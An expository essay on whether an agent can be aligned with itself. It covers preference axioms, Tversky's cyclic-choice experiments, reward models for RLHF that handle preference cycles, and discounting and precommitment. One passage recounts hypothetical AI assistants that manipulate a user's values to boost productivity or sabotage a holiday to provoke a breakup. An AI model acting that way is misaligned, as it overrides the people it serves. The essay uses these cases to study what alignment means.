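# Can an Intelligent Agent Be Fully Aligned with Itself?

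## What it means for an agent to be aligned with itself

An agent is aligned with itself when its parts, choices and later selves all serve what it wants. The term "self-alignment" adapts a word from research on artificial intelligence (AI). According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), alignment in that field commonly means that an AI system acts in accordance with human preferences, values or intentions. That definition involves both a system and the people it serves, while self-alignment involves only the agent. It raises the same questions about a person, a court, a company or a machine: does the agent do what it wants, and is there any one thing that it wants?

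A woman who has made it a rule not to drink alcohol wants a glass of wine at a party. She can't satisfy that desire without breaking a rule she still endorses. A friend who wanted to help her would first have to decide whether "what she wants" is to drink the wine or to keep her rule. Watching her more closely would not necessarily help, since both wants are hers.

### Preferences and the four axioms

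The most exact account of consistency comes from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an agent as an entity, usually an individual person, that is capable of deliberation and action. An agent's preference relation is the record of which of any two options the agent would choose over the other. Decision theorists write A ≾ B when the agent finds B at least as good as A, and if B ≾ A holds as well, the agent is indifferent between them. Four conditions, or axioms, define consistent preferences:

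- Completeness: for any two options A and B, either A ≾ B or B ≾ A. The agent prefers one or is indifferent, and leaves no pair unranked.
- Transitivity: if A ≾ B and B ≾ C, then A ≾ C.
- Continuity: if A ≾ B and B ≾ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having B for certain and taking a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: if A ≾ B, then for any third option C and any probability p, the agent finds "B with probability p, otherwise C" at least as good as "A with probability p, otherwise C". Whatever two gambles have in common should make no difference to the choice between them.

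If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, they rank any finite set of options from worst to best, with ties allowed. A utility function gives each option a number so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher number. At this stage the numbers represent only the order, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 300 work equally well.

An agent's preferences over gambles determine the relative distances between its utilities. Suppose someone likes Amsterdam least as a holiday destination, Bangkok more and Cardiff most, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. This equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the average utility of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1). The scale is arbitrary.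 If Amsterdam has a utility of 1 and Cardiff 5, then Bangkok has a utility of 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this works in general. An agent's preferences over gambles satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, where a gamble with outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on, at probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, has the expected utility

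p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

*Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) gives the proof of this "if and only if" in a form a computer can check. The function u is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. It only summarizes the preferences, so the agent need not calculate it or feel anything that corresponds to it.

What the theorem leaves open is whether any real agent meets the axioms. Independence is where people most famously fail. The French economist Maurice Allais introduced choices of the following type in the early 1950s. Someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whichever ticket comes up, while the other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the remaining 66. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is the same except that the last 66 tickets now pay nothing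 under either option. Many people, often the same ones, now go for the $2,500. But the first choice implies

0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0)

and the second implies the same inequality with the sign reversed. No assignment of utilities to the three sums satisfies both.

Defenders of these choosers point to regret. Ending up with nothing hurts more when one has turned down a certain $2,400, so "nothing" is a worse outcome in the first choice than in the second. Once the outcomes include regret, the contradiction disappears. This is plausible for Allais' case, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the same move can be made for any violation. If theorists may always add a feature to the outcomes after seeing the choice, they can never find anyone inconsistent, and the axioms no longer serve as a standard. Whether an agent's preferences are coherent therefore depends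 in part on how finely theorists describe its options, and they have to fix that description before seeing the choice if the verdict is to mean anything.

The other axioms are also disputed. Continuity implies that no outcome is so bad that an agent would refuse any chance of it, however small, in return for a modest gain. Many people say they would never risk their life for ten dollars, yet they will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, so the axiom may describe their conduct better than their stated principle does. Completeness is harder to defend, because it is not obvious that a reasonable person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. The axiom is true by definition if a preference is just the choice an agent would make, since an agent who has to choose will choose something. But most philosophers understand preference as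 a judgment that explains the choice, and an agent may not have made that judgment.

Michalos (1967), in *Postulates of Rational Preference*, rejected von Neumann and Morgenstern's postulates both as descriptions of how people behave and as principles they ought to follow. The case against them as descriptions has since grown stronger. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, review a long line of psychological research in which people choose differently when a problem is reworded, or weigh losses more heavily than gains. They also point out that many everyday decision problems are intractable, meaning that no feasible amount of calculation would find the best answer. A machine with finite computing power would presumably face the same obstacle. Even so, alignment researchers have traditionally assumed that sufficiently advanced AI, unlike people,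 will maximise expected utility, commonly on the ground that others could trade any less consistent agent out of something it values.

### Alignment as a relation

The four axioms concern an agent's choices and don't cover what goes on inside it, which is where the woman at the party has her difficulty. *The self-unalignment problem* (Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, treats alignment as a relation between two systems: a system A is aligned with a system H when A does what H wants. A relation is reflexive if everything stands in that relation to itself. For example, "is the same age as" is reflexive and "is older than" is not. So for any proposed definition of alignment, we can ask whether H is aligned with H. The post argues that, under most definitions in use, it is either unclear whether human beings are aligned with themselves or clear that they are not.

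In a toy model of the problem, H has three components: a set of parts with different goals, motivations or preferences; a picture of the world that all the parts share; and an aggregation rule that turns what the parts want into one action, given that picture. The model is deliberately loose about what a part is (sometimes it is useful to think of one as a small agent, sometimes not), and it fits a committee as easily as a mind. In the woman's case, one part holds to the rule against drinking and another wants the wine. Both know that the wine is on the bar and what a glass of it would do, and the aggregation rule determines whether she reaches for it.

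"What H wants" can now mean at least three things.

What an agent wants can mean the output of its aggregation rule, so that the woman wants whatever she ends up ordering. Self-alignment is then almost automatic, at least for one decision at a time, because her act is the output. This looks like an exception to the general conclusion about human beings, though a trivial one, since her outputs may still conflict from one evening to the next.

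It can mean what the individual parts want. Here the woman fails at once, and so does any agent whose parts want incompatible things.

It can also mean the output of a Pareto-optimal rule, one whose choices leave no way to give any part more of what it wants without giving another part less. Suppose the woman compromises on half a glass, drunk quickly and with a bad conscience. She breaks her rule and barely enjoys the wine. If the bar also had an alcohol-free wine that she would have enjoyed more, both parts did worse than they needed to, and she was not aligned with herself on this reading. Choosing the alcohol-free wine would be Pareto optimal. But so, arguably, would drinking a full glass of the real thing, since nothing else at the bar would please the part that craves it as much. Pareto optimality therefore rules out wasteful compromises but doesn't settle the dispute between the two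 parts.

The two readings lead to different actions, and the post gives an example of each. In the first, a man asks an AI assistant to make him more productive at work. Friends, family, sport and art compete for his attention, so the assistant tries to make him care less about them. It serves his request, which is the output of his aggregation rule, at the expense of most of his parts. In the second, a man asks for a nice holiday destination for himself and his partner. The assistant simulates years of his inner deliberation, concludes that he would, on reflection, want to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. It attends to his parts, or to its own extrapolation of them, but overrides how he weighs them.

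We could ask the woman which of her two wants she would like to win, and she would probably name the rule. Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar doubt that this settles the question, because people's wishes about their own wishes also conflict, and the whole collection may have many stable resting points. In a comment under the post, Charlie Steiner accepted that there are many resting points but didn't see this as a problem. He thought plenty of them were good, and that any procedure claiming to find a unique one must favour it at some step. Kulveit replied that he worried less about the number of end points than about starting a process that nobody understands. Neither Steiner nor Kulveit assumes that there is one correct answer within the person. If they are right, the claim "this agent is aligned with itself" is incomplete until someone specifies how to interpret "what it wants".

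### Three kinds of coherence

Coherence, an agent's consistency with itself, takes three forms, and an agent can have any of them without the others. Coherence among preferences means that they satisfy the four axioms. Coherence among parts means that some available choice serves them all. Coherence over time means that the agent's later preferences support its earlier plans.

If the woman's craving wins every time, then at every party she ranks wine above the alcohol-free substitute and the substitute above water, and her choices between gambles on the three fit that ranking. She satisfies all four axioms, so an economist could write down her utility function. Her preferences are coherent even though the part of her that made the rule conflicts with the craving. The function doesn't show this conflict because it only summarizes what she chooses, and the part that made the rule has lost every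 time.

Allais' chooser is the opposite case. Her preferences violate independence, and one could invent a cautious part and a greedy part to explain this, but nothing in her behaviour suggests that she is torn. She wants only money, makes both choices readily and would make them again.

An agent's preferences can also be stable over time but inconsistent with each other. A car buyer might compare the first and second of three cars by speed, the second and third by safety, and the first and third by looks, and so prefer the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. Even if she has the same preferences every year, no utility function can represent them, because they form a cycle. Psychologists have found cycles of this kind in people's choices between gambles.

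Decision theorists use Ulysses to illustrate how an agent's preferences can be coherent at each moment but not over time. He is about to sail past the island of the sirens, whose singing makes sailors want to stay for good. He would most like to hear them without being tied up and then continue home. His second choice is to get home tied to the mast, with some humiliation, and his last is to remain on the island. Once he hears the song, he will prefer to remain. Each ranking is complete and transitive, and he may be wholehearted at each moment. He foresees the change and has the crew tie him up, which is sensible given what he expects of himself. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that he falls short of rationality over the whole voyage, because he ends up with only the second-best outcome by his original ranking.

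Ulysses also raises again the problem of what "what he wants" refers to, this time because his preferences change. *Constructive Alignment* says that preferences are layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction, that it is unclear which layer has authority, and that anyone who serves a snapshot of them risks getting a person's longer-term commitments wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise find it unclear what alignment with a single person means once that person's preferences change, or conflict from one context to another. By leaving Ulysses tied, the crew favor the preference he had when he gave the order over the one he has now. There may be good reasons for that, but the four axioms do not supply them, since all four concern preferences at a single time.

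## People who choose in a circle: Tversky's gambles

The buyer who compared three cars by speed, safety and looks ended up with a preference cycle, which no utility function can represent. She is a made-up example, but psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how many real people have preferences like hers.

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, had students choose between possible marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Their choices could form a cycle. Suppose Ann is the most intelligent, second in wealth and the plainest. Beth is the best looking, second in intelligence and the poorest. Clara is the richest, second in looks and the least intelligent. A student who always picks whoever is better on two of the three qualities will choose Ann over Beth, Beth over Clara, and Clara over Ann. May argued that in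 many economic situations, utility theory cannot even approximately reflect what individuals prefer.

But his students compared each pair only once, so a student who answered in a circle might have misread a description or changed her mind halfway through. To rule this out, someone had to give the same people the same choices many times.

### Five gambles and eight students

The psychologist Amos Tversky did so with gambles. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used five of them, each of which paid a sum of money with some probability and otherwise nothing:

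| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

From a to e, the payoff falls by 25 cents at each step while the chance of winning and the expected value rise. Each gamble's card gave the payoff in figures but showed the probability only as the black part of a disc, so a difference of 25 cents was obvious but a difference of 1/24 in probability was hard to see. Tversky expected some people to ignore this small difference between adjacent gambles and choose the higher payoff, but to notice the large difference between a and e and choose the better chance.

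He first invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session and looked for this pattern. Eight showed it, preferring the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs (a and b, b and c, c and d, d and e) but choosing e over a. Only these eight went on to the main experiment. Once a week for five weeks, they chose four times between the gambles in each of the ten possible pairs, making twenty choices per pair. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of a session, each student played one of the gambles he had chosen for real money.

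The choices of the first student show the effect most clearly when we sort the pairs by the difference in the chance of winning:

| Difference in chance of winning | Pairs | How often the student took the higher payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1/24 | a–b, b–c, c–d, d–e | 75%, 85%, 80%, 85% |
| 2/24 | a–c, b–d, c–e | 70%, 65%, 60% |
| 3/24 | a–d, b–e | 45%, 40% |
| 4/24 | a–e | 15% |

This student usually preferred a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but chose e over a in 17 of 20 trials. Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices, and for five of them the cycles were too pronounced to attribute to chance by Tversky's statistical test. The cycles also ran in the direction he had predicted, whereas random choices would have produced as many in the opposite direction.

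### A reasonable rule that goes in a circle

The rule that Tversky had in mind is called a lexicographic semiorder. For the gambles, it has two steps:

1. If the chances of winning differ by no more than some threshold, choose the higher payoff.
2. If they differ by more than the threshold, choose the better chance.

With a threshold of 2/24, which fits the first student well, the rule selects a over c because their chances differ by 2/24 and a pays more. It selects c over e for the same reason. But the chances of a and e differ by 4/24, so the second step applies and the rule selects e. A utility function representing these choices would need u(a) > u(c) > u(e) > u(a), so a would have to score higher than itself. Each choice makes sense by itself, but together they form a cycle because two negligible differences in chance add up to a significant one.

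One of the students described this rule almost exactly when Tversky interviewed him afterwards. When Tversky asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, the student said he didn't think so but wasn't sure. The students generally believed their preferences were transitive, and most thought people's preferences ought to be.

The effect depends heavily on the choice of gambles. Tversky gave 36 other students three sets of five gambles in a single session, and 13 of them met his criterion for a cycle on the original set. Only 6 did on a set with the steps in probability doubled, and 8 did on a set with the steps in payoff reduced from 25 cents to 10. A set produces cycles only if its small steps fall below a person's threshold and its large steps fall above it.

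In a second experiment, Tversky therefore tailored the options to each student. The students chose between imaginary college applicants, each with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He told them that ability mattered most but that the scores were not perfectly reliable. Of 36 students, 15 showed the pattern he wanted in a first session. He estimated how large a difference in ability each of them ignored and created new applicants around that threshold. About 31% of all sets of three applicants then produced a cycle, compared with the 20% he would have expected from people with transitive preferences whose choices were noisy. None of the 15 had noticed that their choices were circular. One of them looked at the record and said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but found the rule a reasonable way to choose when Tversky explained it.

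Tversky thought that the rule was an extreme case of something more common. Many theories of choice assume that people give each option an overall score and then compare the scores. He suggested that people often compare the options on one attribute at a time and add up the advantages and disadvantages. In this model, a person prefers x to y when

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … > 0

where u₁(x) is how much the person values x's first attribute (its payoff, say), and the function φ₁ determines how heavily a difference of a given size counts. He proved that if the options vary in three or more attributes, these preferences are transitive only when every φ is linear, so that a difference twice as large counts exactly twice as much. If there are two attributes, as with the gambles, φ₁ and φ₂ must be the same function apart from a change of unit. The threshold rule breaks this condition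 because it gives small differences in probability no weight at all. But someone who takes every difference into account can also choose in a circle, provided she gives small differences disproportionately little weight.

Tversky doubted that such people are irrational. Comparing two salaries is easier than working out the total value of a job, and a shortcut can come close to a person's considered preferences in most of the situations she meets. His experiments were unusual because he had designed the options to make the shortcut fail. Someone who wanted to take money from these students could design options the same way, using the series of trades known as a money pump. Tversky had asked whether he could produce reliable cycles, and under what conditions. He did not claim that people's preferences are intransitive in general.

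### Cycles or changes of mind

Whether Tversky had produced circular preferences depends on how we interpret a person who answers the same question differently on different occasions. He said that a person prefers A to B if she chooses A more than half the time, and he tested the following condition.

**Weak stochastic transitivity** means that if a person chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time.

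Someone who has one fixed ranking and occasionally slips will meet this condition, because their slips never outnumber their considered choices. If someone violates it over enough repetitions, that is evidence against the idea that they have a fixed ranking and only slip occasionally. There is also a stricter condition.

**Strong stochastic transitivity** means that if a person chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they choose A over C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two rates.

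Strong stochastic transitivity tests whether people's choices fit a single scale, on which each option has a fixed score and people choose the higher-scoring option more reliably when the scores are further apart. If A scores above B and B scores above C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. People must then choose A over C at least as reliably as they choose A over B or B over C. A violation shows that no such scale exists, even if the majority choices form no cycle.

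Neither condition allows for a person whose ranking changes. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a doctoral student, Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her a choice of two places. She picks the alumni center over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two thirds of the time. Her choices look circular and violate weak stochastic transitivity. But she teaches in a different building on each of the three days and always picks the closer place, so on any given day she ranks the places by distance, which can't produce a cycle.

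Changing rankings cannot explain every pattern. In any one ranking of A, B and C, at most two of the three statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A" are true. However often the ranking changes, then, the rates of these three choices cannot add up to more than 200%. Written with P(A,B) for the rate at which A beats B, this is the triangle inequality:

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1

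For up to five options, a set of choice rates can come from changing rankings if and only if it satisfies every inequality of this form. Five invented sets of rates show how the three tests differ:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong | Could changing rankings explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 70% | passes | passes | yes |
| 80% | 80% | 65% | passes | fails | yes |
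| 90% | 90% | 70% | passes | fails | no |
| 66⅔% | 66⅔% | 33⅓% | fails | fails | yes |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | fails | fails | no |

Jim's adviser is in the fourth row. The third row is odder. A wins most often, C wins least often, and there is no cycle, but a person who always chose from some ranking would have to pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

Most of Tversky's evidence disappears when his data are tested against the triangle inequality. His first student chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%. These add up to 215%, above the limit of 200%, but with only twenty choices per pair, some of the excess may be luck. Regenwetter and colleagues found that the student's choices broke 6 of the 20 inequalities for five gambles, all by small margins, and that sampling variation alone would produce a departure this large about a third of the time. Six of the eight students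 broke at least one inequality, but only one student's violations were statistically significant. Since Tversky had picked these eight from 18 because they seemed to choose in circles, a single significant result could be due to chance.

They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used Tversky's gambles, with the payoffs adjusted for inflation, and added two more sets: one with equal expected values and one with prizes such as sandwiches or movie rentals. That gave 54 sets of choices, 3 for each student. Only two violated the inequalities significantly, and both came from the same person. In 23 of the 54, the observed rates satisfied every inequality exactly. This standard was hard to meet, since none of 1,000 data sets simulated from randomly chosen rates outside the limits met it.

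The result is strong evidence that most people do not have a stable cycle over gambles like these, but weaker evidence that nobody does. If someone really does choose in a circle at 70%, as in the last row of the table, her three rates add up to 210%, which is ten points over the limit. But with twenty choices per pair, that total will typically vary by about 18 points from one experiment to the next. It would take roughly 250 choices per pair to reduce the variation to half the excess. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated that their test would detect about 77% of violations, but this was an average over the randomly chosen rates, many of which were further from the limit. They also accepted that some model with intransitive preferences might fit the same data.

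Even if their explanation is right, the incoherence may remain. A person whose ranking of gambles changes from week to week has coherent preferences at any moment but may not be coherent over time. Jim's adviser is coherent in both ways, because she always wants the nearest place. Her choices look inconsistent only because Jim describes the options as "library" and "coffee shop" and leaves out where she is standing. We know of no such hidden reason for the choices of Tversky's students, and the gambles didn't change between sessions.

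### Where the evidence stands

According to Regenwetter and colleagues, Iverson and Falmagne had already shown in 1985 that Tversky used the wrong distribution for his test, and that only one of his violations of weak stochastic transitivity remained significant under the right one. Regenwetter's group counted 110 later studies that still reported Tversky's violations as established, and fewer than ten that acknowledged the correction. In 2005 Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson compared several models by Bayesian methods and sided with Tversky, though none of those models allowed rankings to change. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, wrote that the controversy continued because Tversky's analysis didn't allow each participant to have a different true order of preference.

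Tversky's threshold rule, the best-known explanation of cycles, has also done badly in tests. Birnbaum (2010) devised three new tests of it and related rules, and found few people whose choices between gambles were compatible with any of these rules. The results don't rule out other sources of intransitivity.

The best recent evidence for real cycles comes from a different kind of lottery. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2016) drew on the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox, which arises when lotteries are compared by which is more likely to pay more. For example, suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes: X pays $2, $4 or $9, Y pays $1, $6 or $8, and Z pays $3, $5 or $7. Each pays $5 on average. But X pays more than Y in five of the nine possible combinations of prizes, Y pays more than Z in five of nine, and Z pays more than X in five of nine. Someone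 who always takes the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a circle, with an intelligible reason for each choice. Butler and Pogrebna designed sets of lotteries on this principle and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern, even after considering whether noisy but transitive choice could explain it.

Researchers still disagree about how to separate the possible causes of circular choices, which *Testing Transitivity* lists as random error, changing preferences, differences between individuals and truly intransitive behaviour. On balance, the evidence suggests that stable cycles are rare with ordinary gambles, but that experimenters can produce them with options designed for the purpose. Both findings fit Tversky's view that shortcuts serve people well until someone arranges the options to exploit them.

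### What a single score does to a cycle

Even rare cycles make it awkward to summarize preferences in a utility function, and companies do something close to that when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a program called a reward model learns to score answers in a way that fits their choices. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

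The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that people choose answer A over answer B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 0.85 gives 70%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. The same formula follows from a common model of approximately rational choice that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to e raised to β times its expected utility. When β is zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows she comes ever closer to always taking the better option. With two options, β times the utility plays the part of the score.

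Suppose now that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. To reproduce these rates, the Bradley–Terry model would need

r(A) − r(B) = 0.85
r(B) − r(C) = 0.85
r(C) − r(A) = 0.85

The left-hand sides add up to zero whatever the scores are, and the right-hand sides add up to 2.55, so the equations have no solution. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, finds scores for which each answer's predicted total of wins matches its total in the data. If people compared each pair 100 times, A won 70 times against B and 30 times against C, for a total of 100 wins in 200 comparisons. B and C have the same record. The best fit therefore gives all three answers the same score, so the model predicts 50% for every pair.

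The model would give exactly the same scores if people had chosen between the three answers by tossing a coin. It represents a strong and regular pattern of preference as indifference, and more data won't help, because the error comes from the form of the model.

When the comparisons are uneven, the outcome can be worse. If the data include many comparisons of A with B and of B with C but none of C with A, the model can fit them perfectly, with each score 0.85 above the next. It then predicts that people will choose A over C about 84% of the time, when they would do so only 30% of the time. A language model trained on these scores would learn to give answer A rather than C, even though the people whose choices it learned from would usually choose C.

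The Bradley–Terry model also can't represent some preferences that contain no cycle. Because it puts all answers on one scale, its predictions always satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. It therefore can't reproduce the second row of the table above, in which A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 65% of the time. From the first two rates, it would predict 94% for the third.

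Regenwetter and colleagues' defence of the individual chooser does little to help developers who train assistants on people's judgments. If Jim's adviser supplied the data, all three meeting places would receive the same score, and an assistant trained on it would have no basis for choosing where to send him on a Monday. Adding the day to the prompt would fix this in her case, but developers often don't know what made a rater's ranking change. They also pool the judgments of many raters, and majority preferences can form a circle even when no individual's do.

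### Reward models with a cyclic part

One solution is for the reward model to take both answers as input and predict the winner. This can represent any cycle, but ranking K answers then takes on the order of K² comparisons. Researchers have therefore looked for a formula that still evaluates each answer separately but allows cycles.

The General Preference Model, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, assigns each answer a list of numbers (a vector) instead of a single score. The simplest version uses two numbers, so we can picture each answer as a point on a circle. The strength of the preference for A over B depends on the angle from A to B. A wins if B is less than half a turn anticlockwise from A, and loses if B is less than half a turn clockwise. If A, B and C are spaced a third of a turn apart, in that order anticlockwise, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin.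 With a multiplier of about 0.98, each preference rate is 70%, so the model can represent the example that a single score could not.

But suppose people prefer a fourth answer, D, to all three. The circle can't represent this, because A, B and C would all have to lie within half a turn ahead of D, and three points spaced a third of a turn apart don't fit into half a turn. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a more general result in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. A longer vector can represent some combinations of a cycle and an overall winner, but for any fixed length there is some cycle that it can't represent together with a winner.

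Their own model, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds the two approaches together. The strength of the preference for A over B is

s(A, B) = [r(A) − r(B)] + c(A, B)

where the first part is the difference in scores from the Bradley–Terry model and c(A, B) is the cyclic part from the General Preference Model. The probability that people choose A is then 1 / (1 + e^−s(A, B)). In the example, A, B and C have equal scores and the cyclic part accounts for the 70% rates, while D has a score high enough to beat all of them. The split rests on an earlier theorem that one can divide any such pattern of pairwise preferences, in exactly one way, into a part that follows a ranking and a part that only goes round.

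Huang and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which three answers formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. The hybrid model learned to pick the winner faster than the General Preference Model and reached a higher final accuracy. The two-number version of the General Preference Model never captured the cycle. The gains were much smaller on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. With a small language model as its base, the hybrid averaged 57.6%, against 55.9% for Bradley–Terry and 56.4% for the best version of the General Preference Model. With a larger base model, the hybrid averaged 71.0% and the other two 70.1%. A variant of the larger hybrid without one of its design constraints averaged 71.3%, so differences of this size may have little to do with cycles.

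The artificial data show that the model can learn cycles when they exist, but not how often they occur in people's comparisons of real answers. Huang and colleagues cite Tversky to support the claim that human preferences often go in circles, which is a stronger claim than he made or the later evidence supports. Cycles that come from pooling many raters' judgments may be the better reason to want such a model.

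Developers whose reward model represents a cycle faithfully must also decide what to train towards, because there is no longer a best answer. The usual proposal treats the choice of answers as a game and looks for a strategy that no other strategy beats more than half the time. In the example, this means giving A, B and C a third of the time each. This is sensible if the cycle reflects what people want or a disagreement between them, but less obviously so if it is a by-product of a shortcut. Tversky mentions an earlier study in which business executives who saw their own intransitive choices tended to revise them to fit a ranking. An assistant would need the revised ranking to serve such a person as she would wish on reflection, and neither the equal scores of the Bradley–Terry model nor an accurate representation of her cycle contains it.

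## A person at odds with her later self: delayed rewards and commitment

Tversky's students contradicted themselves from one pair of gambles to the next, whereas Ulysses's preferences were consistent at any given moment but changed as he neared the island. The preferences of people who resolve to start saving next month often change in the same way. When next month comes, they have learned nothing new about their income or needs, yet they resolve to start the month after.

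Economists describe this with a discount function, which gives the weight a person attaches to a benefit according to how far off it is. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) asked which discount functions allow a person to keep her own plans. He imagined someone with a fixed stock of goods to use up over some period, who divides it in the way that seems best to her today. He asked whether she would stick to this plan if she could reconsider whenever she liked, but her tastes and means turned out just as she expected.

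### The one discount function that keeps a plan

Usually she won't. In Strotz's illustration, a person decides in 1956 how to divide her consumption between 1957 and 1958. These are one and two years away, so her decision depends on the ratio of their weights, λ(2)/λ(1), where λ(t) is the weight of a benefit t years off. In 1957 she faces the same decision again, but now the two years are zero and one year away, and the ratio is λ(1)/λ(0). She will confirm her earlier choice only if the two ratios are equal. For her plans to survive reconsideration at any date, every additional year of delay has to reduce the weight by the same factor δ:

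λ(t) = δ^t

This is exponential discounting, which discounts the future at a constant rate of interest. Strotz proved that no other discount function guarantees that a person will later want to follow her original plan. The result also holds for much more complicated problems than using up a stock of goods, as long as the passage of time affects the person's values only by bringing each benefit closer.

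A plan can break down when how much a person values a benefit depends in certain ways on how far off it is. Someone may care more about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday, but she gives the date that extra importance in March as well as in August, so it doesn't upset her plans. If she starts to care more about it merely because it is now tomorrow, that change may upset them.

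Exponential discounting keeps a person's preferences consistent over time, but it doesn't make her prudent. Someone who halves the value of a benefit for every day of delay will hardly ever save and will probably end up poor. Yet she never breaks a resolution, because she never makes one that she will later want to break.

### Ainslie's curve

Strotz supposed that most people are born overvaluing whatever is close at hand, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate. The American psychiatrist George Ainslie has argued since the 1970s that the natural curve, in people and in other animals, is a hyperbola. In the form he later adopted, a reward of size A after a delay D has the present value

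V = A / (1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. Suppose a woman has a k of 0.25 a day and can have either 50 units of something on one date or 100 units ten days later. The table shows how she values them as the first date approaches.

| Days until the smaller reward | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.3 | 11.8 | the 100 |
| 10 | 14.3 | 16.7 | the 100 |
| 6 | 20.0 | 20.0 | neither |
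| 3 | 28.6 | 23.5 | the 50 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 28.6 | the 50 |

She prefers the larger reward while the smaller one is more than six days away, then switches. Ten extra days add little to an already long wait, but they are the whole wait when she could have the 50 at once. An exponential discounter would never switch. She would always prefer the 100 if she discounted by less than about 6.7% a day, and always prefer the 50 if she discounted by more.

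According to Strotz, a woman who foresees her switch can respond in two ways. The first is precommitment, which means removing the option to switch, or attaching a penalty to it, in advance. Twenty days ahead, she values the 50 she expects to take at 8.3, slightly less than she values a guaranteed 71 on the later date. She would therefore give up as much as 29 of the 100 units to make sure that she waits. Strotz had his university spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest from being paid sooner.

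The other response, which he called consistent planning, is to consider only the plans she will actually follow and pick the best of them. In this example, she budgets for the 50. She no longer deceives herself, but she gets the outcome she considered worse when she was planning.

Precommitment looks so attractive in theory that Strotz thought its rarity needed explaining. He attributed it to uncertainty. People don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they also make sacrifices to keep their options open.

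### Locked savings and smokers' deposits

Precommitment is useful only to people who expect to change their minds. Accepting a restriction that brings no other benefit therefore suggests that a person knows about the conflict with her later self. Two experiments with the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao, tested whether people would accept such restrictions.

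For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a bank and then offered 710 of them a new savings account. Clients chose a date or an amount as their goal and could not withdraw anything until they reached it, except for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, but 202 people (28%) opened it. Most of them also paid a small fee for a money box that only the bank could unlock.

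After a year, people offered the locked account had on average increased their savings at the bank by 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group, or about 80% of what they had held before. The estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level. Another group received the same visit and encouragement to save, but no locked account. Compared with this group, the average gain was 288 pesos, which could easily be due to chance. A few large balances can distort an average, but there is firmer statistical evidence that the offer made people more likely to increase their savings at all, by about six percentage points compared with the encouraged group. Half the locked accounts never received a second deposit, so only about one in seven people offered one got much use out of it.

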